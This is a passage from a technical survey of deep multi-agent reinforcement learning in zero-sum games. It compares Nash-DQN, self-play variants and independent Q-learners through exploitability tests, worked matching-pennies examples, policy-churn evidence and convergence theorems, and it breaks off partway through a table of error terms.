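- In self-play, each player in turn learns to beat the opponent's latest policy.
- In fictitious self-play, it learns to beat the average of all the opponent's past policies.
- Neural fictitious self-play trains a network to imitate that average.
- Policy space response oracles (PSRO) uses an equilibrium mixture of past policies instead of a plain average.

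The first tests used two randomly generated games, one with three states, three actions per player and three moves, and the other with six of each. Ding and colleagues trained a network with each method for 50,000 episodes, then froze it and trained a new DQN for 30,000 episodes to exploit it.

These games are not symmetric, so the exploiter's raw reward is misleading. At equilibrium, the exploiting side already earns 0.296 in the smaller game and 0.131 in the larger one. The table shows what the exploiter earned beyond that:

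| Frozen policy | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| PSRO | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Nash-DQN | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Nash-DQN with exploiter | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Exact equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.08 |

Before the correction, Nash-DQN seems to lose about half as much as self-play in the smaller game (0.39 against 0.74), but after the correction it loses less than a quarter as much.

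Each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes whose rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, so the standard error is about 0.03 to 0.04. The larger gaps between the Nash methods and the others are much bigger than this, but the difference between the two Nash methods in the larger game is not. The standard error does not include variation between training runs.

In the smaller game, Nash-DQN's gap also barely shrank after the first 10,000 episodes, falling from 0.11 to 0.10 by episode 50,000. With enough exploration, a tabular learner's gap would have kept approaching zero.

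The last row of the table shows the trained exploiter's result against an exact equilibrium. A perfect exploiter would earn exactly 0 beyond the game's value, and the trained one earned slightly less, so in games this small a trained exploiter comes close to a true best response.

### Nash-DQN in six video games

Ding and colleagues then trained all six methods on five two-player Atari games and Slime Volleyball, again for 50,000 episodes each. The networks read the console's memory instead of the screen, and episodes stopped after 300 steps. The exploiter was a fresh DQN with the same architecture, which trained for 10,000 episodes against each frozen policy. The table gives the highest point on its smoothed reward curve, so lower numbers are better for the frozen policy:

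| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Neural fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 68.89 | 89.30 | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 6.03 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.34 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
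| Surround | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Nash-DQN has the best (lowest) score in all five Atari games. The exploiter variant, which should explore better, does worse than plain Nash-DQN in each game, and in Boxing it also does worse than neural fictitious self-play. In Slime Volleyball, most methods score close to zero, and plain Nash-DQN is slightly behind three others.

In Boxing, some self-play policies learned to stay in a corner and avoid contact. Ding and colleagues note that this works reasonably well against an average player, who may never find how to reach the boxer. A dedicated exploiter soon does and scores heavily. The Nash-DQN policies instead approach the opponent and fight.

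The training conditions differed. The Nash methods reduced their random exploration 50 times more slowly than the others, which restarted their exploration with each new best response. The baselines that learn successive best responses also had to beat the current opponent by a set margin, 80 points in Boxing, before moving on to the next one. These choices may be reasonable for each method, but they make it harder to attribute the whole difference to the equilibrium solver.

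According to the main text, this table reports the best model for each method and an appendix reports averages, but the appendix describes them the other way around. Neither description fits all the numbers. In Boxing, the self-play figures (68.89 in the table, 24.91 in the appendix) suggest that the appendix has the best models, while the Nash-DQN figures (−74.57 in the table, −55.47 in the appendix) suggest that the table does. The ranking in Boxing and Pong is similar in both versions, but the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

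### What a trained exploiter can show

Ding and colleagues treat all six video games as symmetric, so the value of each game is zero. An equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least 0 against any opponent, and so does a best response. The exploiter that scored −74.57 in Boxing was at least 74.57 points worse than a best response. It learned too poorly for its score to measure how exploitable Nash-DQN is.

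In general, a trained exploiter gives a lower bound:

exploitability ≥ exploiter's average reward − value of the game to the exploiter

A positive score is strong evidence that a policy is exploitable, because a real opponent could use the same weakness. In Surround, every method's score is positive and even Nash-DQN loses by about 1, so none of these policies is an equilibrium. A negative score is uninformative, because every policy's exploitability is at least 0. Small positive scores also need caution, since the highest point on a noisy curve tends to be too high. For example, Nash-DQN's score of 0.20 in Slime Volleyball has a standard deviation of 0.71.

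Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their exploiters are probably weaker than true best responses, but take the negative scores as a sign that Nash-DQN is extremely difficult to exploit. The comparison between methods supports a weaker claim, that Nash-DQN policies are harder for a DQN to exploit than self-play policies. The same kind of exploiter with the same training budget found large weaknesses in the self-play policies and none in most Nash-DQN policies.

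This could be because the policies are close to equilibrium, or because they are so strong against beginners that a new learner rarely wins a point and has little to learn from. The exploiter had a fifth of the training that the frozen policy had, so Ding and colleagues extended some of the exploiters' training to 50,000 episodes. Most of the Nash policies remained hard to exploit, but the exploiters made progress in Double Dunk, where each side controls two players.

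A stronger test could start the exploiter from a copy of the frozen policy, so that it begins with a score near 0 in a symmetric game instead of losing almost every exchange. Training several kinds of exploiter and keeping the best score would also tighten the bound, since each one can only raise it, but no finite set of exploiters can prove that a policy is unexploitable. In a small game, a researcher can compute the exact best response with dynamic programming and check how far the trained exploiter falls short of it, but no such check exists for Boxing.

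### Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning

Gautam and colleagues (2025) applied the relaxation idea of Diddigi and colleagues to a joint-action network. Their method, Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning, mixes the value of the current state into the target with a relaxation weight ω, where ω = 1 gives ordinary minimax Q-learning. (SOR stands for successive over-relaxation.)

The algorithm trains one network and copies it into a target network every 100 steps and an evaluation network every 500 steps. The evaluation network determines player 1's mixed strategy in the targets, so this strategy stays the same through five updates of the target network. The targets use player 2's best response to it. The method lies between value iteration, which would change the strategy at every target-network update, and policy iteration, which would change it only after the values had converged.

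The convergence proof replaces all of this with a single linear recursion in the weights θ:

θ ← (1 − α) θ + α [ F(θ) + noise ]

where F(θ) is the average of the features φ times the target. This form is valid only if the average of φφᵀ is the identity matrix, a condition that Gautam and colleagues don't state.

The proof also assumes that F is a contraction, which does not follow from the identity condition. Suppose the features in the Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example are about 0.63 and 1.26 instead of 1 and 2. Their squares then average 1, so the rewriting is correct. But F multiplies the weight by 1.08, so the recursion diverges.

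The experiments used grid soccer and a game in which a guard tries to catch an invader before it reaches a door, each with versions of 49 and 121 states. On the larger soccer game, the final training loss was 0.177 for ordinary minimax Q-learning, 0.021 for ω = 1.2, 0.356 for ω = 2 and 0.039 for ω = 2.5. The loss showed no steady trend as ω increased in the other games either, though the best setting always had a lower loss than ordinary minimax Q-learning.

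Training loss is a poor measure of playing strength because it is the distance between the network's outputs and targets that the network itself helped produce, and changing ω changes those targets. Gautam and colleagues report the loss and the learned state values but not match results or exploitability, so their experiments do not show that the relaxed learner plays better.

In soccer, every ω above 1 is also outside the range the theory allows, because two players who step into free squares always change the state. The bound on the contraction factor is then ωγ + ω − 1. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.95 and ω = 1.2, the bound is 1.34, which is above 1, so even a tabular version would have no convergence guarantee.

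## Two independent Q-networks and the moving target

Minimax-Q and Nash-DQN need to see the opponent's action and solve a matrix game for every update. Independent learning avoids both by letting each player run ordinary Q-learning on its own actions and rewards, as if the opponent were part of the environment. When player 1 plays a in state s, receives r and arrives in s', it makes the update

q1(s,a) ← q1(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a' q1(s',a') − q1(s,a) ]

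Player 2 does the same with its own action b and its reward −r.

### A different problem after every update

If player 2's policy ν never changes, player 1's average target is

(T_ν q)(s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) [ r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) max_a' q(s',a') ]

T_ν is the Bellman operator of a single-agent problem, so under the usual conditions tabular Q-learning converges to the values of player 1's best response to ν.

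When player 2 also learns, ν changes, and each new ν gives a new operator with a new fixed point. This breaks the third premise of the tabular proof, that the operator does not depend on the players' policies. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) write the same equation for a team of learners and identify the other players' policies as its only non-stationary part.

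A small change in player 2's policy can move the fixed point a long way. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and player 2 shifts at most a fraction δ of its action probability in any state, the fixed point moves by at most 2δ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, a 1% shift can change a value by as much as 2, where values range from −10 to 10.

This problem is separate from the instability of linear approximation. The Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example diverges with no active opponent, because two states share a weight. Two independent learners can fail to converge even when each stores its Q-values in an exact table and none of those values grows large.

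### Matching pennies with two tables

In this example, both players in matching pennies learn independently with a learning rate of 0.5 and always choose the action with the higher value. Play ends after each round, so there is no next state and the discount factor has no effect. Player 1, who wants the coins to match, starts with values of 0.2 for heads and 0 for tails. Player 2 starts with 0.1 for heads and 0 for tails.

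| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's new values (heads, tails) | Player 2's new values (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 0.60, 0 | −0.45, 0 |
| 2 | heads | tails | −0.20, 0 | −0.45, 0.50 |
| 3 | tails | tails | −0.20, 0.50 | −0.45, −0.25 |
| 4 | tails | tails | −0.20, 0.75 | −0.45, −0.63 |
| 5 | tails | heads | −0.20, −0.13 | 0.28, −0.63 |
| 6 | tails | heads | −0.20, −0.56 | 0.64, −0.63 |
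| 7 | heads | heads | 0.40, −0.56 | −0.18, −0.63 |

By round 7, play has gone through all four outcomes and returned to the first. It can never settle, because the value of the loser's current action falls toward −1 while the value of its other action stays above −1, so the loser eventually switches. The winner's current action only gains value, so the winner does not switch. After the loser switches, the players' roles are reversed.

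The stretches between switches also get longer. In the first 30 rounds, they last 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 rounds. Each time a player gives up an action, that action's value is lower than before, and it takes more losses to fall below that value the next time. A smaller learning rate changes the timing but not the order of the outcomes.

Both policies are pure at every moment, so the Nash gap is 2, the largest possible in this game. The score still looks like equilibrium play because each player wins 15 of the 30 rounds.

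If a joint table had been trained on the same 30 rounds, starting from 0, every entry would have ended within 0.02 of its correct value. Each of its four entries has a fixed payoff to learn, and each outcome came up at least six times.

### What networks add

A table update can change the greedy action in only one state, but a network update can change it in many. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured this effect in 15 Atari games by comparing each network with a copy that was one update older. A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for one type of deep Q-learning agent and about 6% for another. In Pong, the rate was still about 5% late in training, when the agent's performance had stopped changing. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in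 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

The churn persisted with a fixed training data distribution and with observed returns in place of bootstrapped targets. It fell sharply only with a linear function in place of a deep network. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how changes in values and changes in policy cause further changes in each other in states outside the training batch.

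These experiments had one learner each. With two learners, each player's greedy policy is part of the other's environment, so churn at this rate would alter rewards and transitions in up to a tenth of the states after every update. The effect may be strongest in games with mixed equilibria. Schaul and colleagues found more churn where the best two actions have similar values, and at a mixed equilibrium all the actions a player uses have the same value. Switching between them doesn't change the player's expected payoff at first, but it can reverse the opponent's best response.

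Churn can help learning as well as harm it. In many of the games, agents learned well without any random exploration, apparently because the changes in their policies provided enough exploration.

The replay buffer causes a different problem, because the rewards it stores for a player's own actions become outdated when the opponent changes strategy. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies has again switched from 70% heads to 30%, and a share f of the moves in player 1's buffer came after the switch. The average reward for heads in the buffer is then 0.4 − 0.8f, so heads looks better than tails until half the buffer is new. With a buffer of a million moves, that takes 500,000 moves, and by then player 2 may have switched again.

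The target network adds another delay because player 1's targets come from an older copy of its own Q-network. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the buffer and the periodic target update as two separate sources of non-stationarity that tabular Q-learning does not have.

### Two networks play Pong

Independent Q-networks still often learn to play well. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each paddle in Pong its own DQN, which saw only the screen and its own rewards. The networks trained together for 12.5 million steps, while the share of random moves fell from 100% to 5%.

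A player always received −1 for conceding a point. The reward for scoring, ρ, varied from 1, which makes the game zero-sum, to −1, which penalizes both players whenever either misses the ball. After training, each pair played ten test games:

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (competitive) | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
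| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 (cooperative) | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive players served quickly and hit angled shots off the walls. The cooperative players often moved to the top edge of the screen, where a random move can take a paddle in only one direction, and hit the ball straight back and forth, which could keep it in play indefinitely. They also avoided serving, since a new point could only lower their reward, and random moves take about 400 frames to restart play. The paddle-hit average for ρ = −1 has a standard deviation of 543 because only some rallies settled into the straight back-and-forth pattern.

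Cooperative Pong is an easy case for independent learners. Both players have the same goal, so once they learn to rally endlessly, neither has a reason to change its policy, and nothing drives them to cycle as in matching pennies.

In the 2017 journal version, Tampuu and colleagues tested the networks from the competitive game against new opponents. A DQN trained against another learner beat a single-player DQN, trained against the game's built-in player, by an average score of 21–2. It also beat three of four hand-coded players and lost to the strongest by an average of 1.3 points, while the single-player DQN lost to all four. They explain that the single-player DQN had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in player. A changing opponent makes the learning problem non-stationary, but it also exposes the learner to more situations.

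The learned values were still wrong. In most competitive positions both networks predicted future rewards near 0.5, although the two players' expected returns must add up to zero. Tampuu and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate. Old data could also cause this, because each network's values may reflect good replies to an opponent that has since changed.

### Newer tests, and what they measure

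Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, compared independent learners in Pong with methods designed for several agents, and the 2022 journal version added two more Atari games. Each method trained for 12 million steps, and the trained players then met each other on both sides of the screen. The table shows each method's win rate:

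| Method | Boxing | Pong | Space War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent DQN | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| DRON (DQN with an opponent model) | 84% | 90% | 68% |
| Independent PPO | 68% | 36% | 52% |
| MADDPG (trains on joint actions) | 54% | 28% | 72% |
| MAPPO (trains on joint information) | 64% | 40% | 66% |

Independent DQN did at least as well as most of the specialized methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that Pong rewards quick reactions, so a player can move its paddle to meet the ball in much the same way against any opponent. If the best response hardly depends on ν, changes in ν hardly move the target.

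The comparison in the 2021 experiments has weaknesses. The two DQN methods used networks with layers of 512 and 256 units, while the other methods used two layers of 64, and nobody tuned the settings. A draw counted as a win for both sides. The "independent" players also shared one network, which received a label indicating which paddle it controlled. Without that label, every method except one with a memory struggled in Pong.

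Win rates against a fixed set of opponents are also a poor measure of how exploitable a player is. Ding and colleagues trained exploiters that beat the self-play DQNs in Pong, but in that version of self-play one player stays frozen while the other learns, so the result does not cover two networks that learn at the same time.

The best recent evidence on exploitability comes from Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote programs that compute exact best responses in five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, methods built on fictitious play, mixtures of past policies and similar game-theoretic ideas did not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and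 here learned by playing against themselves.

Rudolph and colleagues did not test plain independent DQN. They point out that some value-based learners can't represent mixed strategies, which makes them maximally exploitable in rock-paper-scissors. The successful methods can represent mixed strategies, reward randomness, and limit how much the policy changes at each step. This suggests that greedy play may be a bigger problem for independent learners than ignoring the opponent's actions.

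### Softmax play

Softmax play gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where τ is the temperature. Play is nearly random when τ is high and becomes greedy as τ approaches 0. Under softmax, a small change in values causes a small change in play. If one of two actions is ahead by 0.01 and an update puts it behind by 0.01, a greedy player switches completely, but a softmax player with τ = 0.1 only lowers its probability of choosing that action from 52.5% to 47.5%.

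Softmax play can stop the cycling. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) shows that in an idealized, continuous-time version of Q-learning, play in two-player, two-action games always converges if the temperature is above zero. In rock-paper-scissors, *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) finds that randomness from just one player is enough for convergence. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a two-state version of matching pennies, where player 1 wins if the actions match in one state and if they differ in the other. Play converges with enough exploration. Without exploration, it runs in closed cycles if players ignore future rewards and can become chaotic if they take them into account.

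The drawback is that play converges to a smoothed equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier matrix, with payoffs 3 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row, the Nash equilibrium has player 1 playing top half the time and player 2 playing left a quarter of the time. With τ = 1, the smoothed equilibrium has top at about 62% and left at about 38%, and the Nash gap is 0.38. With τ = 0.1, the gap is 0.03.

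But a low temperature makes learning less stable. Suppose the players in matching pennies update both of their values every round toward the correct averages. Small disturbances then die out only if

α < 2τ²/(1 + τ²)

With τ = 1, any learning rate below 1 works, but with τ = 0.1 the rate has to be below 0.02. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) describes the same trade-off for smoothed best responses in general. Less smoothing approximates the Nash equilibrium better but causes more cycling, and smaller learning rates restore stability but slow learning.

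Ozdaglar and colleagues report a theorem by Leslie and Collins that independent Q-learning with softmax play converges in a repeated zero-sum matrix game. In a Markov game, the value of the next state also changes as the players learn. The usual fix is to update state values more slowly than action values, as in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023). Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, also combine a fast and a slow estimate.

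### Optimistic updates

Hysteretic Q-learning uses the normal learning rate α when the error is positive and a smaller rate β when it is negative. Lenient learning ignores many negative errors early in training and gradually stops doing so. Both methods are meant to keep a player from giving up a good action too soon, since a teammate's exploration may have caused a bad result. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies both to deep Q-networks in cooperative games.

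In a zero-sum game, the opponent causes bad results on purpose. Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and an action in matching pennies wins a quarter of the time. Its true value is −0.5, but the hysteretic value settles around +0.25, so the player would mistake a losing action for a winning one. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even in cooperative games, hysteretic learners tend toward poor policies when rewards are random and misleading.

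### Correcting for the age of the data

Foerster and colleagues tried two ways to make old data usable. One is importance sampling, which multiplies each stored move's error by the probability that the other players would make the same moves now, divided by the probability when the data was stored. In the matching pennies example, player 1's stored wins with heads get a weight of 0.3/0.7 and its losses with heads get 0.7/0.3. This changes the average for heads from 0.4 to −0.4, the correct value.

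The weights become extreme when the other players are nearly deterministic. If an opponent who showed heads 99% of the time now shows tails 99% of the time, the few stored moves with tails get a weight of 99 and the rest get about 0.01. The method also requires the opponent's action probabilities, which a rival is unlikely to share, whereas a joint Q-function needs only the opponent's actions.

The other approach adds a "fingerprint" to the network's input, consisting of the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time of the move. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training, without any information about the other players' policies.

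Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where three or five learners each controlled one soldier against the game's built-in opponent. Learners with no replay buffer did worst, so replaying stale data was better than replaying none. Fingerprints greatly improved networks without memory, while importance sampling helped only slightly. In the three-soldier battles, neither method helped networks with memory, which could partly infer the stage of training from how randomly the soldiers were moving.

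The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still recommends fingerprints, but they may be much less useful between opponents than between teammates. The StarCraft learners were teammates whose play improved fairly steadily, so the age of a move was a good indicator of their skill. In the matching pennies cycle, the opponent's policy at one time is a poor guide to its later policy, and a network would have to extrapolate from older iterations to the current one.

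### Modeling the opponent or its actions

A player could also make its value function depend on the opponent's policy. In matching pennies, if player 2 shows heads with probability y, then q1(heads; y) = 2y − 1, and this formula stays the same when y changes. Foerster and colleagues trace the idea to Tesauro's hyper-Q-learning and say it becomes impractical when the opponent's policy is a large network. DRON uses observations of the opponent instead. In the Atari comparison, its win rate was higher than plain DQN's only in Pong, by 2 percentage points, and was lower in Boxing and Space War. An accurate model doesn't remove the cycle either, because two players who each choose a greedy reply to the other's latest policy will keep switching.

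Learning values for joint actions removes the stale rewards. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes MADDPG, which trains a joint value function for each player but lets each player act on its own observations. These values still change with the players' policies, unlike the optimal joint Q-function that minimax-Q learns.

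## Algorithms with a convergence proof, and what they assume

Nash-DQN and pairs of independent Q-networks often learn to play well, but no convergence proof applies to either of them as people train them in practice. For other algorithms, there is a proof that the players approach equilibrium. The guarantees differ, and each depends on assumptions about the game, the features or how the players explore.

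### What a proof can promise

The weakest promise is convergence in the limit, which is what Littman and Szepesvári proved for minimax-Q.

A last-iterate bound limits the Nash gap of the players' final policies, so it suits anyone who wants to train for a fixed time and then use those policies.

Regret is the sum of a learner's shortfalls over all training games. For a learner that controls one player, the shortfall in a game is the game's value minus the average payoff of the learner's policy against the opponent it faces. If regret grows more slowly than the number of games, the average shortfall approaches zero, but the policies can still be bad. In the matching pennies cycle, each player won 15 of 30 rounds, so neither had any regret by this measure, although the Nash gap was 2 in every round. A learner that controls both players can add up Nash gaps instead. If the average gap is small,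 the policies from a randomly chosen training game have a small expected gap.

Sample complexity is the number of moves a learner needs to get within ε of equilibrium. It is much easier to bound if the learner has a simulator, because the learner then doesn't have to reach each state through play.

### Games that are linear themselves

Linear Q-learning can diverge because the result of a Bellman step may lie outside what the features can represent. Bellman completeness rules this out by assumption. One way to guarantee it is to require the game itself to be linear. *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* defines such a linear Markov game by two conditions, here without the dependence on the move number:

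r(s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)·θ and P(s'|s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)·μ(s')

The learner knows the d features φ but not the weights θ and μ(s'). Whatever values V the next states have, the Bellman step then gives

r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) V(s') = φ(s,a,b)·[ θ + γ Σ_s' μ(s') V(s') ]

The bracketed term is a single vector of d weights, so the features can represent the result exactly. Apart from sampling noise, the best fit leaves that result unchanged, and the combined step remains a contraction in the maximum norm.

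The Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example is not linear in this sense. If it were, some fixed weighting of the features would equal 1 at every entry, because next-state probabilities add up to 1. The example has a single feature with the values 1 and 2, so no such weighting exists.

The condition is very restrictive in games without randomness, where each row of the transition table has a 1 for one next state and 0 everywhere else. Rows that lead to different states are linearly independent, so the game needs at least as many features as there are states that can follow some move. Grid soccer without randomness would need more than 5 million features on a 40 by 40 grid, because every state can follow itself when both players stand still. Linear games are a better model when the next-state distribution for every move is a mixture of the same few distributions.

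*Feature-Based Q-Learning for Two-Player Stochastic Games* (Jia, Yang and Wang, 2019) assumes that players take turns and that transition probabilities are linear in the features. The learner knows the rewards and has a simulator. It first chooses K state-action pairs with linearly independent feature vectors, where K is the number of features. In each round it draws many next states for each pair, averages their estimated values and solves K linear equations for the new weights. Because the transitions are linear, K correct averages determine the correct Bellman step for every other pair. Sampling errors can grow by at most a factor L, which depends on the choice of pairs.

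Apart from logarithmic factors, this takes KL²/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) samples. The power of 1 − γ is high partly because a strategy based on slightly wrong values can lose 1/(1 − γ) times the error in those values. Jia and colleagues' second algorithm avoids this loss by keeping its value estimates below what the current strategy earns. In a game, these low estimates protect only one player, so the algorithm also uses estimates that approach the value from above for the other player, and combines the two strategies. It needs K/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples. With 900 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, L = 1 and all constants set to 1, the first algorithm needs 9 × 10¹¹ samples and the second 9 × 10⁸.

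Neither count depends on the number of states, so the method would scale to very large games. The difficult parts are finding features that satisfy the assumption and building a simulator that can start from any state.

### Optimism without a simulator

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, study games that last H moves and in which both players move at once. The learner has no simulator and has to explore by playing the games.

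After each game, the learner works backward from the last move and fits weights by least squares to all recorded moves, with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the target. It then adds a bonus to each Q-value to get an upper estimate and subtracts the bonus to get a lower one. The bonus is large where the data contain little information about an entry's features. With one-hot features and n visits to an entry, it is proportional to 1/√(1 + n).

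Player 1 treats the upper estimates as its payoffs, and player 2 tries to minimize the lower ones. Both players are therefore drawn to actions they know little about. But the two tables no longer describe a zero-sum game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game is computationally hard. Xie and colleagues instead use a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over pairs of actions such that neither player would gain by committing to a fixed action before the draw. A linear program can find one.

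Any such distribution is good enough. Since player 1 can't gain by committing to another action, its average upper estimate is at least as high as what a best reply to player 2's part of the distribution would earn. Likewise, the average lower estimate is no higher than what player 1 would keep against player 2's best reply. The difference between the two averages therefore bounds the Nash gap, and it shrinks along with the bonuses. (These equilibria can jump when payoffs change slightly, which would break the statistical argument, so the algorithm rounds its estimates to a grid.)

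Over T moves, the Nash gaps add up to at most about √(d³H³T), where d is the number of features and H is the number of moves per game. The same bound holds for regret when the learner controls one player and can see the actions of an arbitrary opponent. With 900 features and ten-move games whose returns range from −10 to 10, the bound on the average gap falls to 1 after about 7 × 10¹³ moves.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time but needs a lot of computation. The learner refits after every game and must compute an equilibrium at each recorded next state, so 100,000 games of ten moves would require solving about 5 × 10¹⁰ linear programs.

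*Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (2021) studies a related class of games whose transition probabilities are an unknown mixture of d known models. Its algorithm has regret of about dH√T, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

### General function classes

According to *Representation Learning for General-Sum Low-Rank Markov Games* (2022), the first algorithms for zero-sum Markov games with general function classes came in 2021 from Huang et al. and Jin et al. The number of samples these algorithms need depends on the minimax Eluder dimension of the function class.

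The ordinary Eluder dimension of a function class is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the values at earlier inputs never determine the next value. For a table this is the number of entries, and for d linear features it is roughly d. *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (2022) also lists some kernel models among the classes with a low dimension. A neural network that can produce a narrow bump anywhere has a high dimension, because the absence of a bump at one input doesn't rule out a bump at another. The theory therefore covers neural networks in principle, but its sample counts for them can be as large as for a table.

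These algorithms are also hard to run. They typically keep every function that fits the data so far and act on the most optimistic one. For a neural network, this means searching for the most optimistic weights that still fit the data well enough, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them.

### Two-timescale Q-learning

All of these algorithms need a learner that controls both players or at least sees both actions. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* instead gives a last-iterate bound for two independent learners with linear features, each of which observes only the state and its own reward. Each player keeps four sets of weights:

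| Weights | Purpose | When they change |
|---|---|---|
| w | Estimate the player's own-action values | Every move, with learning rate α |
| θ | Slow copy of w that sets the policy | Every move, with a much smaller rate β |
| w̄ | Frozen copy of w, used in targets | Every K moves |
| θ̄ | Frozen copy of θ, used in targets | Every K moves |

On each move, a player updates its slow weights, draws an action a with probability proportional to exp(q(s,a;θ)/τ), and then updates its fast weights:

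θ ← θ + β (w − θ)

w ← w + α [ r + γ v(s') − q(s,a;w) ] φ(s,a)

Here v(s') is the average of the frozen values q(s',a';w̄) under the softmax policy that θ̄ defines. The algorithm clips these values to the possible range of returns. If an update takes w outside a ball of radius M, the algorithm moves w back to the edge.

With β = 1, the slow copy always equals w, and the method becomes independent DQN with softmax play and no replay buffer. The theorem requires β to be far smaller than α, so the opponent hardly changes while the fast weights are learning. The target v is also frozen for K moves, so fitting the fast weights is an ordinary regression problem.

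While v is frozen, each state is a matrix game with payoffs r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) v(s'). The players approach an equilibrium of each game, and the equilibrium values become the next v. Each round of K moves therefore approximates one step of minimax value iteration, although no player sees a joint Q-value.

### Why the slow copy settles

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two players' payoff matrices in one state, and let x₁ and x₂ be their slow action values there. If the fast estimates are accurate, player 1's slow values follow

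x₁ ← x₁ + β [ X₁σ(x₂) − x₁ ]

where σ(x₂) is player 2's softmax policy. Player 2's values change in the same way. Repeating the update turns x₁ into the payoffs against a weighted average of player 2's past policies, in which each policy's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − β with every later move. Each player is therefore replying to the opponent's average play over a long stretch of moves. In the matching pennies cycle, by contrast, each player's values depended mostly on the last few rounds. Game theorists know this kind of learning as smoothed best response.

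It converges in zero-sum games because the regularized Nash gap keeps falling. This gap is the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies, when each player's payoff includes a bonus of τ times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its policy. The gap is zero only at the smoothed equilibrium.

When a player moves toward its best reply, its own possible gain shrinks, but the opponent's payoffs also change, which could increase the opponent's possible gain. In a zero-sum game these side effects cancel, because the payoffs of the two best replies against each other sum to zero. In continuous time, the gap therefore shrinks at a rate at least equal to its current size. With discrete steps, the proof shows that a closely related quantity is multiplied by at most 1 − β/2 at each step, apart from an error proportional to β²/τ.

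The slow values may not correspond exactly to any average of policies (for example, they start at zero), so the proof uses a related quantity instead. This quantity is based on the real policies that come closest to producing the slow values, with a penalty added for the mismatch.

The players also keep separate state values, v₁ and v₂, which may not add up to zero, so the matrix games may not be exactly zero-sum. The proof shows that the sum v₁ + v₂ shrinks by a factor of γ each round, apart from estimation errors.

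### The theorem, term by term

After T rounds of K moves each, the expected Nash gap is at most a constant times the sum of seven terms. In the table, A is the larger of the two players' action counts, z is roughly the number of moves before the starting state stops mattering, and λ measures how well play covers the features. The last column shows what it takes to reduce each term to 0.1 when γ = 0.9, A = 2 and the constant, z and λ are all 1.

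| Term | Source of the error | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A²Tγ^(T−1) / (τ²(1−γ)⁴) | Stopping after T rounds | T ≥ 302 |
| τ log A / (1−γ)² | Softmax play | τ ≤ 0.0014 |
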